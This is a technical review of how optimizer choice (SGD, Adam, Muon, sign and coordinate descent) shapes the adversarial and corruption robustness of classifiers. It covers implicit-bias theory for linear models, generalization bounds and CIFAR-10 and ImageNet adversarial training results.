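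Ma and colleagues also turned weight decay off for all three optimizers. This makes the comparison cleaner, but many practitioners use AdamW, whose weight decay limits the size of the largest weight. We can infer little from their results about how AdamW would compare with SGD plus weight decay.

#### Lipschitz bounds

To connect their linear analysis with deep networks, Ma and colleagues estimated each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Computing this constant exactly is intractable for large networks, so they multiplied together the constants of the individual layers, which gives an upper bound.

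| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.21 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.83 | 8.12 | 5.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.81 | 28.70 | 37.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.41 | 41.87 | 41.71 |
| SVHN | 22.65 | 30.45 | 28.31 |
| Caltech101 | 18.53 | 26.20 | 45.84 |
| Imagenette | 23.99 | 28.55 | 27.11 |

SGD has the smallest bound on all seven datasets, and on five of them, ranking the three optimizers from smallest to largest bound also ranks them from highest to lowest average accuracy under perturbation. The sizes of the differences match much less closely. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is only 4% above SGD's, but its average accuracy is 10 points lower. On SVHN, its bound is 34% higher, but its average accuracy is only 3.5 points lower.

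One reason is that the product combines the worst cases of every layer, which a real input may never produce all at once. Another is that the bound doesn't account for the size of the network's scores. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the bound but changes no prediction, with or without an attack. A fair comparison would divide each network's score margin by its bound, as the guarantees for two-layer networks do. Without weight decay, weights can grow by different amounts under different optimizers, so some of the difference in the table may reflect the scale of the scores rather than robustness.

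### Muon on corrupted images and text

These comparisons don't include Muon, which is too recent. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how larger models trained with Muon handle corrupted inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and a vision transformer with 22 million weights for 300 epochs on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also trained two GPT-2-style language models, with 124 million and 354 million weights, on web text. They tuned each optimizer's learning rate on clean data and kept the architecture, data and length of training the same.

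The experiments used practical versions of the optimizers. "Adam" in the vision experiments was AdamW, and SGD also had decoupled weight decay. Muon trained only the main weight matrices, while SGD trained the other parameters in the ResNet and Adam or AdamW trained them in the transformers. The language experiments left out SGD because it trains language models poorly.

For images, Ruan and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a standard test that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. For text, they inserted, dropped, swapped or replaced letters to imitate typing errors.

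| Model | Best average on corrupted inputs | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Muon | SGD slightly better on blur and digital corruptions; SGD beat Adam |
| Vision transformer | Muon | Muon best on all four families of corruption; Adam beat SGD |
| Both language models | Muon | Muon beat Adam on all four kinds of typing error |

The ranking of SGD and Adam reversed between the two vision models. Ma and colleagues found SGD ahead in almost every case, but they trained mainly convolutional networks. Their one vision transformer had already been trained with Adam, and they used the three optimizers only to retrain its final part. SGD's advantage may therefore be specific to convolutional networks, at least for corrupted images.

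It is also unclear how much of Muon's lead comes from robustness. Ruan and colleagues compared accuracy on corrupted images, where a network that is better at recognizing objects in general would also score higher. The drop from each network's clean accuracy would measure robustness more directly.

#### Corruption is not a worst-case attack

Ruan and colleagues generated their typing errors once and gave every model the same text. As they point out, this differs from an attack that adapts to each model. The corrupted images in ImageNet-C are also fixed in advance.

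In a linear model with weights w, random noise with standard deviation σ in each of d inputs has an ℓ2 norm of about σ√d, but it typically changes the score by only σ‖w‖₂ because most of its effects cancel. An attacker with the same ℓ2 budget can choose changes that all push the score in the same direction, moving it by σ√d‖w‖₂. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the attacker changes the score about 55 times as much as the noise typically does.

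Ma and colleagues' vision transformer was also much more robust to noise than to attack. After they retrained its final part with SGD, it classified 91% of images correctly under the strongest noise they tested, but an ℓ∞ attack of size 1/255 reduced its accuracy to 1.3%. Muon's results on ImageNet-C are therefore weak evidence of how networks trained with it would perform under attack.

#### Larger margins between classes

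Ruan and colleagues attribute Muon's lead to its larger logit margins. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. To measure margins inside a network, they fitted a linear map from each layer's output to the logits. Muon had the largest average margin in most layers of the vision transformer and the smaller language model. At the vision transformer's last layer, the margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD.

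Like the Lipschitz bounds, these margins depend on the scale of the scores, so a larger margin does not necessarily mean that a network is harder to attack. The paper also says in one place that the margins were measured on corrupted inputs and in another that they were measured on clean inputs.

Ruan and colleagues support the explanation with a theorem about a linear classifier whose classes form groups, such as breeds of dog within the group of dogs. Each class has one input of size a that it shares with its group and another of size b that no other class has. They prove that when idealized versions of the optimizers reach the same training loss, spectral descent has a larger average margin than sign descent. Its average margin is also larger than gradient descent's until the loss becomes extremely small.

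This is because sign descent separates the groups too much. If a = b and each group has 100 classes, sign descent separates classes in different groups by twice as much as classes in the same group, while spectral descent separates them by only 1.09 times as much. Telling two breeds in the same group apart is the harder task here, and at a given loss, spectral descent's more balanced scores leave a larger margin between them.

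But the larger margin does not improve ℓ2 robustness in this example. The nearest decision boundary is always with another class in the same group. To separate these two classes, both methods use only the two input coordinates that distinguish them, with equal and opposite weights, so the distance formula gives a robust radius of b/√2 for both optimizers. No classifier can do better, because b/√2 is half the distance between the two classes' inputs.

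## When does matching the norms help on unseen data, and what does it cost in standard accuracy?

The linear guarantees in the earlier sections concern the training points, and the experiments on unseen images used ordinary training. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis and colleagues studied how the optimizer affects a linear classifier's robust accuracy on new inputs after adversarial training. Their analysis suggests that matching the optimizer to the attack helps when only a few inputs determine the label, but can hurt when many inputs determine the label and each example contains only a few of them.

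### Steepest descent on worst-case inputs

Since the worst perturbation lowers every score yᵢ w·xᵢ of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the attack norm, the exponential loss on the perturbed points is

L(w) = sum over i of exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + ε‖w‖∗).

Adversarial training thus adds ε‖w‖∗ to each exponent. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this term is ε‖w‖₁.

The optimizer's own norm, written ‖·‖ᵣ here, can be any ℓr norm and need not be related to the attack. Suppose that some linear classifier withstands all the allowed perturbations of the training points. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that steepest flow then maximizes the worst-case margin,

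smallest (yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖∗) / ‖w‖ᵣ.

Equivalently, the weights approach the direction of the classifier with the smallest ‖w‖ᵣ among those that give every perturbed training point a score of at least 1. Li and colleagues had already proved this for gradient descent, where the norm is ℓ2.

The proof is the same as the one for ordinary training, except for one extra step. Let u be a classifier with ‖u‖ᵣ = 1 and the largest worst-case margin, γ. In adversarial training, the negative gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ − εv, where v is the slope of ‖w‖∗. Because v has size 1 in the attack norm, u·v is at most ‖u‖∗, so the inner product of u with each vector in the sum is at least yᵢ u·xᵢ − ε‖u‖∗, which is at least γ.

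The theorem covers every r from 1 upward but assumes that the flow exists. In the conference version, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that it does only for r strictly between 1 and infinity, and only if training starts at a lower loss than that of the zero vector. The proof leaves out coordinate descent and sign descent, because their steps can jump when two slopes tie (coordinate descent) or a slope changes sign (sign descent).

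### A mixture of two norms

Adversarial training does not replace the optimizer's bias with the one that suits the attack. It mixes the two. To see this, scale each classifier so that its smallest unperturbed score is 1. Since no worst-case margin exceeds γ,

1 − ε‖w‖∗ ≤ γ‖w‖ᵣ,

with equality for the classifier that training approaches. Rearranging shows that this classifier solves

minimize ‖w‖ᵣ + λ‖w‖∗ subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i, with λ = ε/γ.

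Tsilivis and colleagues give this form without working out λ, and credit Li and colleagues with the gradient descent version. At ε = 0, only the optimizer's norm matters. As ε grows, γ shrinks, so λ rises faster than ε and the attack's dual norm gradually comes to outweigh the optimizer's norm.

The training point x = (3, 1) from earlier sections shows the change. The table gives the solutions under ℓ∞ adversarial training and their robust radii against ℓ∞ attacks.

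| ε in training | λ for gradient descent | Gradient descent | Robust radius | Sign descent | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (3, 1) | 2.50 | (1, 1) | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | (5, 1) | 2.67 | (1, 1) | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 3.00 | (1, 0) | 3.00 |

Coordinate descent finds (1, 0), with a radius of 3, in every row. Gradient descent moves toward that solution as ε increases, while sign descent's solution doesn't change at first. Once ε exceeds 1, the attacker can reverse the sign of the second input. Any weight on that input then lowers the worst-case score, so all three optimizers give it zero weight.

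They agree here at half the largest feasible ε, which is 3. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for any separable dataset, the choice of norm stops mattering at the largest feasible ε, written ε* below. Only classifiers with the largest possible robust radius can withstand an attack of that size, and all of them have a worst-case margin of zero, whichever norm is in the denominator.

This describes what happens as ε approaches ε*. At exactly ε*, no classifier gives every perturbed point a positive score, so the loss cannot reach zero, which the convergence proof requires. Optimizers can still pick different classifiers if several share the largest radius.

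### A bound on robust test error

Tsilivis and colleagues reason about new inputs using a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. If the class can fit almost any labels, a perfect training score is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new data.

They assume that some true rule w⋆ labels every input correctly, even under attack. Here w⋆ is scaled to give every perturbed input a score of at least 1. Let n be the number of training points, d the number of inputs, and X∞ and X₂ the largest ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of any training point. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size ε, the following bounds on robust test error each hold with 95% probability:

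- ℓ1 solution: (2/√n) · ‖w⋆‖₁ · (X∞√(2 ln 2d) + ε) + 4.1/√n
- ℓ2 solution: (2/√n) · ‖w⋆‖₂ · (X₂ + ε√d) + 4.1/√n

(The paper's main text has a factor of 1/2 where these have 2, but the proof supports 2.)

The "ℓ1 solution" is the classifier with the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits the perturbed training points. Coordinate descent approaches this solution, while gradient descent approaches the ℓ2 solution.

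The factor √d appears in the second bound because the norms don't match. The ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm, so limiting the ℓ2 norm does little to limit the damage from an ℓ∞ attack when the number of inputs, d, is large.

This factor is not just the result of a loose proof. Frank and colleagues present upper and lower bounds on the complexity from 2020 work by Pranjal Awasthi, Natalie Frank and Mehryar Mohri. The attack terms in the two bounds differ only by a factor of √2. But the lower bound applies to the whole class of classifiers with a limited ℓ2 norm, and the one that gradient descent finds can still do much better.

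The bounds also show why the dual norm isn't always the right choice. Matching the norms removes the factor of √d but replaces ‖w⋆‖₂ with ‖w⋆‖₁, which can be up to √d times larger. Which effect is stronger depends on the true rule and the data.

### Sparse and dense rules, sparse and dense data

Tsilivis and colleagues compare four cases. A vector is dense if most of its d entries have a size of about 1, and k-sparse if only k of them do and the rest are zero. The table gives the part of each bound that differs between the two solutions, without the factor 2/√n. It uses d = 512, k = 4 and nonzero entries of 1 or −1.

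| True rule | Data | ℓ1 solution | ℓ2 solution | Lower bound on error at ε = 0 | As ε grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε | ℓ2 | The ratio between them shrinks |
| Sparse | Dense | 14.9 + 4ε | 45.3 + 45.3ε | ℓ1 | ℓ1, by a widening gap |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | 45.3 + 512ε | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Sparse | Sparse | 14.9 + 4ε | 4 + 45.3ε | ℓ2 | ℓ1 once ε exceeds about 0.26 |

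Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because rescaling the true rule multiplies both entries by the same number.

When the rule and the data are both dense, the ℓ2 bound is lower at ε = 0, but by a factor of only √(2 ln 2d), which is about 3.7 here and grows very slowly with d. The attack adds the same amount to both bounds. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore expect a small advantage for ℓ2 without an attack and similar results with a strong one.

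When the rule is sparse and the data is dense, the ℓ1 solution has a smaller bound than the ℓ2 solution even without an attack. Most input features are irrelevant to the label, and a small ℓ1 norm favours classifiers that ignore them. An attack widens the gap, because each unit of ε adds about 11 times as much to the ℓ2 bound as to the ℓ1 bound.

The harm from mismatched norms is clearest when both the rule and the data are sparse. Without an attack, the two bounds differ only by the same slowly growing factor as in the dense case. Under attack, the ℓ2 bound grows with √d, even though the inputs and the rule each use only four entries, because the attacker can change all 512.

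When the true rule is dense and the data are sparse, ℓ1, the norm that matches the ℓ∞ attack, has the worse bound, by a factor of about 42 at ε = 0. It stays worse at every attack size the true rule can withstand. The rule's score on an input with four nonzero entries is at most 4, and the rule's ℓ1 norm is 512, so it can withstand an ℓ∞ attack of at most 4/512, or about 0.008. At that size the ℓ1 bound is still almost 39 times larger.

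A small example shows how the matched solution fails. Suppose the label is the sign of the sum of four inputs, and the training set contains (1.1, 1, 0, 0) with label +1 and (0, 0, −1.1, −1) with label −1. Coordinate descent uses only the input with the larger magnitude in each example, while gradient descent uses all four inputs.

| Optimizer | Direction | ℓ∞ radius on the training set | Score on the new input (0, 1, 0, 1) | ℓ∞ radius on the new input |
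|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (1.1, 1, 1.1, 1) | 0.53 | 2 | 0.48 |

Coordinate descent increases the radius on the training set by about 5%, but it gives the new example a score of zero, so it can't label that example even without an attack. When data is sparse, a new example often depends on features that an ℓ1 solution leaves out because the training points didn't require them.

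These comparisons are between upper bounds on the error. The solution with the smaller bound does not necessarily have the smaller error, so Tsilivis and colleagues also ran simulations.

### Simulations with linear classifiers

Each data point x in the experiments had 512 inputs and was labelled by the sign of w⋆·x, where w⋆ was a random rule. Dense vectors had normally distributed entries, and sparse ones had entries of −1, 0 and 1. The appendix appears to swap its descriptions of the two cases that mix dense and sparse vectors. The training sets had between 64 and 1,024 points, and each test set had 262,144.

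They compared coordinate descent, gradient descent and a diagonal linear network trained by gradient descent, which also has an ℓ1 bias. The experiment had three steps:

1. Run coordinate descent without an attack for 100,000 iterations to estimate ε*, the largest feasible ℓ∞ perturbation for that training set.
2. Train each method adversarially with ε set to a fraction of ε*, and stop at a training loss of 0.001 or after 200,000 iterations.
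3. Measure the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, both at the ε used in training.

Nearly all runs reached 100% robust training accuracy, so the gap is essentially the robust error on new data. The exceptions were runs on the largest training sets with sparse data, where the margins were small and training converged very slowly.

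With a dense rule and dense data, the three methods generalized similarly without an attack. Under adversarial training with ε = ε*/2, coordinate descent and the diagonal network did much better than gradient descent. When training data were scarce, the gap in robust generalization exceeded 20 percentage points. The ℓ1 bias helped more than the bounds had suggested, since they predicted similar results under attack.

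With dense data and a rule that used about four inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were already ahead without an attack, and adversarial training at ε*/4 widened their lead. With very sparse data and a dense rule, coordinate descent had no advantage over gradient descent even under attack, as the bounds predicted.

Tsilivis and colleagues also averaged the difference between gradient descent and coordinate descent over all training-set sizes, for several levels of sparsity. Coordinate descent's advantage grew as ε rose from 0 to ε*/4. It should eventually shrink, because all the optimizers approach the same solution near ε*. The choice of optimizer therefore matters most at intermediate attack sizes, where the attack is strong enough to exploit a mismatch and the optimizers still find different solutions.

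#### How far the simulations test the theory

The training runs stopped well before the theoretical limit. Under steepest flow from zero, the margin is guaranteed to be at least γ·ln(1/L)/(ln(1/L) + ln n) when the summed loss has fallen to L. For L = 0.001 and 64 training points, this bound is only 62% of the maximum margin γ. The simulations therefore show that the optimizers' biases appear early enough to matter, but not that the classifiers had reached the predicted solutions.

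The attack size also changes with training-set size, the horizontal axis of the plots. Each training set has its own ε*, and adding points can only lower it, so a larger training set usually comes with a weaker attack. Comparing two optimizers at the same training-set size is fair, but an optimizer's improvement with more data is partly due to the weaker attacks.

The bounds assume that the true rule withstands every attack. This fails for normally distributed data because some inputs always lie very close to the true boundary. With a dense random rule and 512-dimensional inputs, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05 can push about 63% of inputs across the boundary. Robust error then counts an attack as successful even if it changes the correct answer along with the classifier's prediction.

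*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) counts only "consistent" attacks, which leave the true label unchanged. For adversarially trained linear classifiers, the error from these attacks falls faster than ordinary robust error as the number of training points per input dimension grows. Some of the robust error in simulations like these may therefore remain whichever optimizer is used. The optimizers can still be compared, since the data and attack are the same for each, but the absolute error rates are hard to interpret.

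### The cost in standard accuracy

In each simulation, Tsilivis and colleagues also measured the adversarially trained classifiers' standard accuracy, which is their accuracy on unperturbed test inputs. With a dense rule, dense data and ε = ε*/2, coordinate descent, the optimizer matched to the attack, had higher robust accuracy than gradient descent but lower standard accuracy.

The conference version reports no such trade-off when the rule is sparse and the data is dense. In that setting, ignoring most input features is correct with or without an attack, so the ℓ1 bias helps both standard and robust accuracy.

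To see where the trade-off comes from, we can split robust error into two parts, as Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, do:

robust error = standard error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one. A bias toward using few input features can raise the standard error and still lower the sum of the standard and boundary errors, if it reduces the boundary error by more.

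Suppose the true rule gives the first input a weight of 10 and each of 100 other inputs a weight of 1, and all inputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. We can compare the true rule with a classifier that uses only the first input.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.05 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 100% | 70% | 44% |
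| First input only | 75% | 73% | 71% |

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can flip the true rule's prediction on an example when its score is within ε‖w‖₁ of zero. The rule's ℓ1 norm is 110 and its scores have a standard deviation of about 14, so an attack of size 0.1 can shift a score by about 0.8 standard deviations. The same attack shifts the other classifier's score by only 0.1 standard deviations. The 100 weak inputs together carry half the variance of the true score, so ignoring them lowers standard accuracy by 25 points. But using them lets an ℓ∞ attacker shift the score through 100 more inputs.

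Coordinate descent may have beaten the predictions on dense data because a less accurate classifier can be more robust when the true rule is itself easy to attack. The bounds exclude this case by assuming that the true rule is perfectly robust, so that no other classifier could be more robust. The loss in accuracy is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent enough. In the example at ε = 0.1, the single-input classifier makes fewer errors overall only if attackers perturb more than about 48% of inputs.

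A mismatch does not reliably protect standard accuracy, either. With a sparse rule, it lowers both standard and robust accuracy. With a dense rule and sparse data, the ℓ1 solution has the worse error bound with or without an attack, so matching the optimizer to the attack may lower standard accuracy without improving robustness.

### When the best norm lies between the two

Comparing only ℓ1 and ℓ2 solutions can make the choice of norm look more clear-cut than it is. Vilucchio and colleagues calculated the exact test errors of adversarially trained linear classifiers with an explicit penalty on the weights, in the limit where the numbers of training points and input features grow in proportion. The features were normally distributed, and simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the calculations.

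Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty did better than the ℓ2 penalty when the attack was strong and there were few training points per input. With scarce data, its advantage came from a lower boundary error. As the number of training points per input approached zero, this error vanished for the ℓ1 penalty but not for the ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalty.

They then set the number of training points equal to the number of inputs and varied the exponent r in the penalty, a sum of |wᵢ|^r. The best r moved smoothly from 2 toward 1 as the attack grew stronger. At intermediate strengths, an r between 1 and 2 gave a lower robust error than either extreme. Matching the attack norm exactly is therefore best only when the attack is strong enough.

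The same pattern held for attacks that allow larger changes along some directions than others. Under these attacks, a penalty in the dual of the attack norm gave lower robust error than the alternatives, and the margin grew with ε.

These results suggest that steepest descent in a norm such as ℓ1.5 could outperform both gradient descent and coordinate descent against moderate ℓ∞ attacks. This is less certain for optimizers than for penalties, because a penalty matches the limit of steepest descent only as its strength shrinks to zero, and Vilucchio and colleagues tuned each penalty's strength for the best results. A user would also have to tune r, which makes getting robustness from the optimizer alone less appealing.

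### The cost of running the matched optimizer

Coordinate descent can be hard to use even where theory favours it. It is slow on large models, and Tsilivis and colleagues had difficulty running it with large perturbations in both linear models and neural networks. The diagonal network, which updates all its weights at once, performed similarly in the simulations but needed a small step size and very small starting weights, about 0.00003 each.

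Gradient descent converges slowly under ℓ∞ attacks. Feng and Paudice proved that it reaches the ℓ2 solution for the perturbed points with any constant step size, whereas Li and colleagues had required step sizes exponentially small in the number of inputs. The distance from the limiting direction shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. That rate is exact for one dataset with two training points.

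The loss can also rise repeatedly during training, because ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Suppose an input is smaller than ε, so that its best weight is zero. Gradient descent first gives it a small positive weight. The penalty then pushes the weight below zero, the next step pushes it back, and so on. One such weight raises the loss only slightly, but the loss depends on the sum of all their sizes.

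Feng and Paudice proved a worst-case version of this. For any number of steps T above 64/ε, with ε below 2, they constructed a single training point on which the loss after T steps stays above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. Ordinary training has no such lower bound, and a well-chosen large step size can make its loss fall roughly like 1/T². The training point has one input equal to 2 and 16T⁴ tiny ones. For ε = 1, that means at least 286 million inputs, so the result doesn't show that ordinary datasets are this difficult. On any fixed dataset that some linear classifier can fit robustly, the loss after t steps still falls roughly like 1/t.

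Coordinate descent would handle this example easily, because the first weight always has the steepest slope, so the tiny inputs never receive any weight. The optimizer that matches the attack can therefore also be easier to train with, although this advantage depends on one input being dominant.

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) analyzes the path of stochastic gradient descent during adversarial training. It covers only ℓ2 attacks, whose norm gradient descent already matches, so it does not show which optimizer to choose.

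## Which optimizer gives the most robust networks under adversarial training?

No optimizer has produced the most robust networks in every experiment. SGD with momentum has the longest record of good results. In a 2026 study, Muon produced more robust wide convolutional networks than SGD did, but the study's SGD networks were much less robust than ones other researchers had trained with the same architecture in 2020. Learning rate, weight decay and the point at which training stops can matter as much as the optimizer.

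### Gradient descent and sign descent on MNIST

Tsilivis and colleagues adversarially trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell 2s from 7s, using 100 random MNIST images and ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. On test images, sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three random seeds. In ordinary training, the choice between them made little difference.

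The gradient descent networks also showed robust overfitting, meaning that their robust accuracy peaked and then fell on test data while it kept rising on training data. The networks trained with sign descent did not overfit this way. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that an optimizer's implicit bias may take effect late in adversarial training, when it can cause or prevent overfitting.

With convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, the order reversed. Gradient descent was more robust than sign descent, and its lead grew with fewer training images or a stronger attack.

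Neither result clearly supports the linear pairing. Sign descent is steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm, so it suits ℓ1 attacks, and we would expect it to do worse than gradient descent against ℓ∞ attacks. It did better on the two-layer networks, even though they are homogeneous and so closer to the theory. It did worse on the convolutional networks, as expected, but their constant terms make them non-homogeneous, so the theory doesn't cover them. With the same two optimizers and the same attack norm, changing the network and the task reversed the result, so the norms alone can't predict it.

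In an appendix, Tsilivis and colleagues explain that they expected each optimizer to favour a margin in its own norm, but they call extending this to adversarial training of networks a "leap of faith". This expectation implies only that the two optimizers should find different solutions, not which would be more robust. They left out coordinate descent as impractical, so the experiment compares two mismatched optimizers.

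Speed could also explain part of the gap. Both methods trained the two-layer networks with a step size of 0.00001, but sign descent's steps don't shrink as the loss falls, so its weights may have moved much further after fitting the data.

### How SGD became the usual choice

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared optimizers on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. They trained ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and about 48 million weights, for 110 epochs. They kept the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) that did best against a ten-step attack. The robust accuracies below were measured against AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of strong attacks.

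| Optimizer | Initial learning rate | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, robust | WRN-34-10, standard | WRN-34-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.1 | 82.5% | 48.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |
| Adam | 0.0001 | 83.2% | 44.0% | 81.0% | 46.5% |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 81.7% | 42.4% | 80.7% | 45.8% |

SGD's robust accuracy was 4.5 points higher than Adam's on the smaller network and 5.7 points higher on the larger one. Three variants of SGD came within about half a point of plain SGD. On ResNet-18, Adam had slightly higher standard accuracy than SGD, so its lower robust accuracy there was not due to a general failure to learn.

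Weight decay had an effect of about the same size. When Pang and colleagues lowered it from 0.0005 to 0.0001 on WRN-34-10 with SGD, robust accuracy fell from 52.2% to 46.4%, while standard accuracy stayed close to 86%. AdamW shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. If it kept the default decay of 0.0005, it removed only 0.000005% of each weight per step, or about 0.2% over the whole run. SGD with momentum 0.9 removes about 0.05% per step at its initial learning rate, ten thousand times as much. At that setting, AdamW trained with almost no weight decay, which could explain much of its deficit.

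#### Noisy gradients

Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, asked whether SGD with momentum suits adversarial training. They measured the gradients of individual training examples on CIFAR-10. Under attacks of size 8/255, the average gradient was more than twice as long as in ordinary training, and the variance was 57% higher. When the learning rate dropped late in training, both fell in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training.

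A few examples with very large gradients can then dominate the batch average. To prevent this, Dabouei and colleagues shortened, before averaging, any example's gradient that exceeded a fixed length. They compared this with two simpler methods, limiting the batch's average gradient and normalizing it. The results are averages over three runs with ResNet-18, and the last two columns use a 20-step attack.

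| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Best checkpoint, 20-step attack | Last checkpoint, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 84.7% | 46.8% | 50.9% | 44.2% |
| Limit on the batch gradient | 84.0% | 47.6% | 51.9% | 46.6% |
| Normalized batch gradient | 83.7% | 47.8% | 52.0% | 46.8% |
| Limit on each example's gradient | 83.4% | 49.2% | 53.0% | 52.8% |

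Limiting each example's gradient raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and nearly eliminated robust overfitting. (The printed figure for overfitting, a relative drop of 3.9%, does not match the reported accuracies, which give 0.5%.) Excluding the time spent on the attack, the full method took more than eight times as long per step as SGD. An approximation took only 25% longer and raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points.

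Later work cites this paper as evidence that SGD is more robust than adaptive methods, but its main experiments do not include Adam. Those experiments show that plain SGD can be improved without replacing the ℓ2 norm.

### Muon against SGD and AdamW

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. They trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. With each optimizer, they trained each network four times, once each against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and once against a mixture that picks ℓ∞ or ℓ1 at random for every batch. They used the usual attack sizes of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 12 for ℓ1 and 0.5 for ℓ2.

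The table gives robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks after ℓ∞ training. Each cell lists the result for the best checkpoint, followed by the result for the last checkpoint.

| Network | Weights | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 45.8% / 41.7% | 39.6% / 38.6% | 43.9% / 43.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | 48 million | 44.1% / 37.2% | 42.5% / 41.4% | 46.7% / 43.8% |
| WRN-34-20 | 193 million | 41.1% / 39.2% | 42.6% / 40.9% | 46.6% / 46.8% |
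| ViT-B (transformer) | 86 million | 31.0% / 26.2% | 12.1% / 12.9% | 30.4% / 19.9% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 303 million | 34.3% / 25.6% | 12.9% / 6.1% | 31.8% / 23.0% |

Muon had the best results on the two wide convolutional networks. On the transformers, SGD's best checkpoint beat Muon's in six of eight comparisons, which covered all four kinds of training and tested each network against the attack it was trained on.

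SGD also led on ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against the mixture of attacks. SGD's best checkpoint had 56.0% standard accuracy and 22.2% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 48.4% and 19.0% for Muon and 42.4% and 7.6% for AdamW. By the last checkpoint, all three had between 7% and 10% robust accuracy. These figures come from 2,000 validation images, so a gap of one or two points could be due to chance.

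#### Where Muon's lead comes from

On WRN-34-10, Muon had the highest standard accuracy as well as the highest robust accuracy. The difference between the two is the boundary error.

| Optimizer | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 83.2% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| SGD | 80.0% | 44.1% | 35.9% |
| AdamW | 69.9% | 42.5% | 27.5% |

Muon's boundary error is slightly larger than SGD's, so its lead in robust accuracy comes entirely from labelling more images correctly before any attack. AdamW has by far the smallest boundary error, and it comes last in robust accuracy only because it mislabels 30% of the images before any attack.

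Yan and colleagues also tested the WRN-34-10 networks on adversarial images made to attack an ordinarily trained PreActResNet-18. The network trained with Muon again had the highest accuracy, but each network lost only 3.3 to 3.6 points from its standard accuracy, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each network classifies ordinary images.

#### A test with ℓ1 attacks

Yan and colleagues included ℓ1 attacks, which the experiments on ordinary training left out and for which the linear rule favours Adam. After adversarial training against ℓ1 attacks, the attack and AdamW's bias should both favour weights with a small ℓ∞ norm, so AdamW should do at least as well as the other optimizers. The table shows robust accuracy against ℓ1 attacks at the last checkpoint.

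| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 53.2% | 49.7% | 57.6% |
| WRN-34-10 | 51.0% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| WRN-34-20 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 60.0% |
| ViT-B | 43.1% | 15.7% | 34.8% |
| ViT-L | 28.2% | 13.0% | 39.1% |

AdamW had the lowest robust accuracy on all five networks. This is evidence against the linear rule as a guide to adversarial training of deep networks, but it isn't conclusive. AdamW also had the lowest standard accuracy on all five, so poor tuning could explain both results.

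### Best and last checkpoints

SGD and Muon showed robust overfitting in most of these runs. On WRN-34-10 with ℓ∞ training, robust accuracy fell between the best and last checkpoints by 6.9 points with SGD, 2.9 with Muon and 1.1 with AdamW. On ViT-B, it fell more with Muon (10.4 points) than with SGD (4.8).

The worst case was Muon on WRN-34-20 with the mixture of attacks. Its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%. Someone monitoring only ℓ∞ robustness would have missed the drop in ℓ1 robustness.

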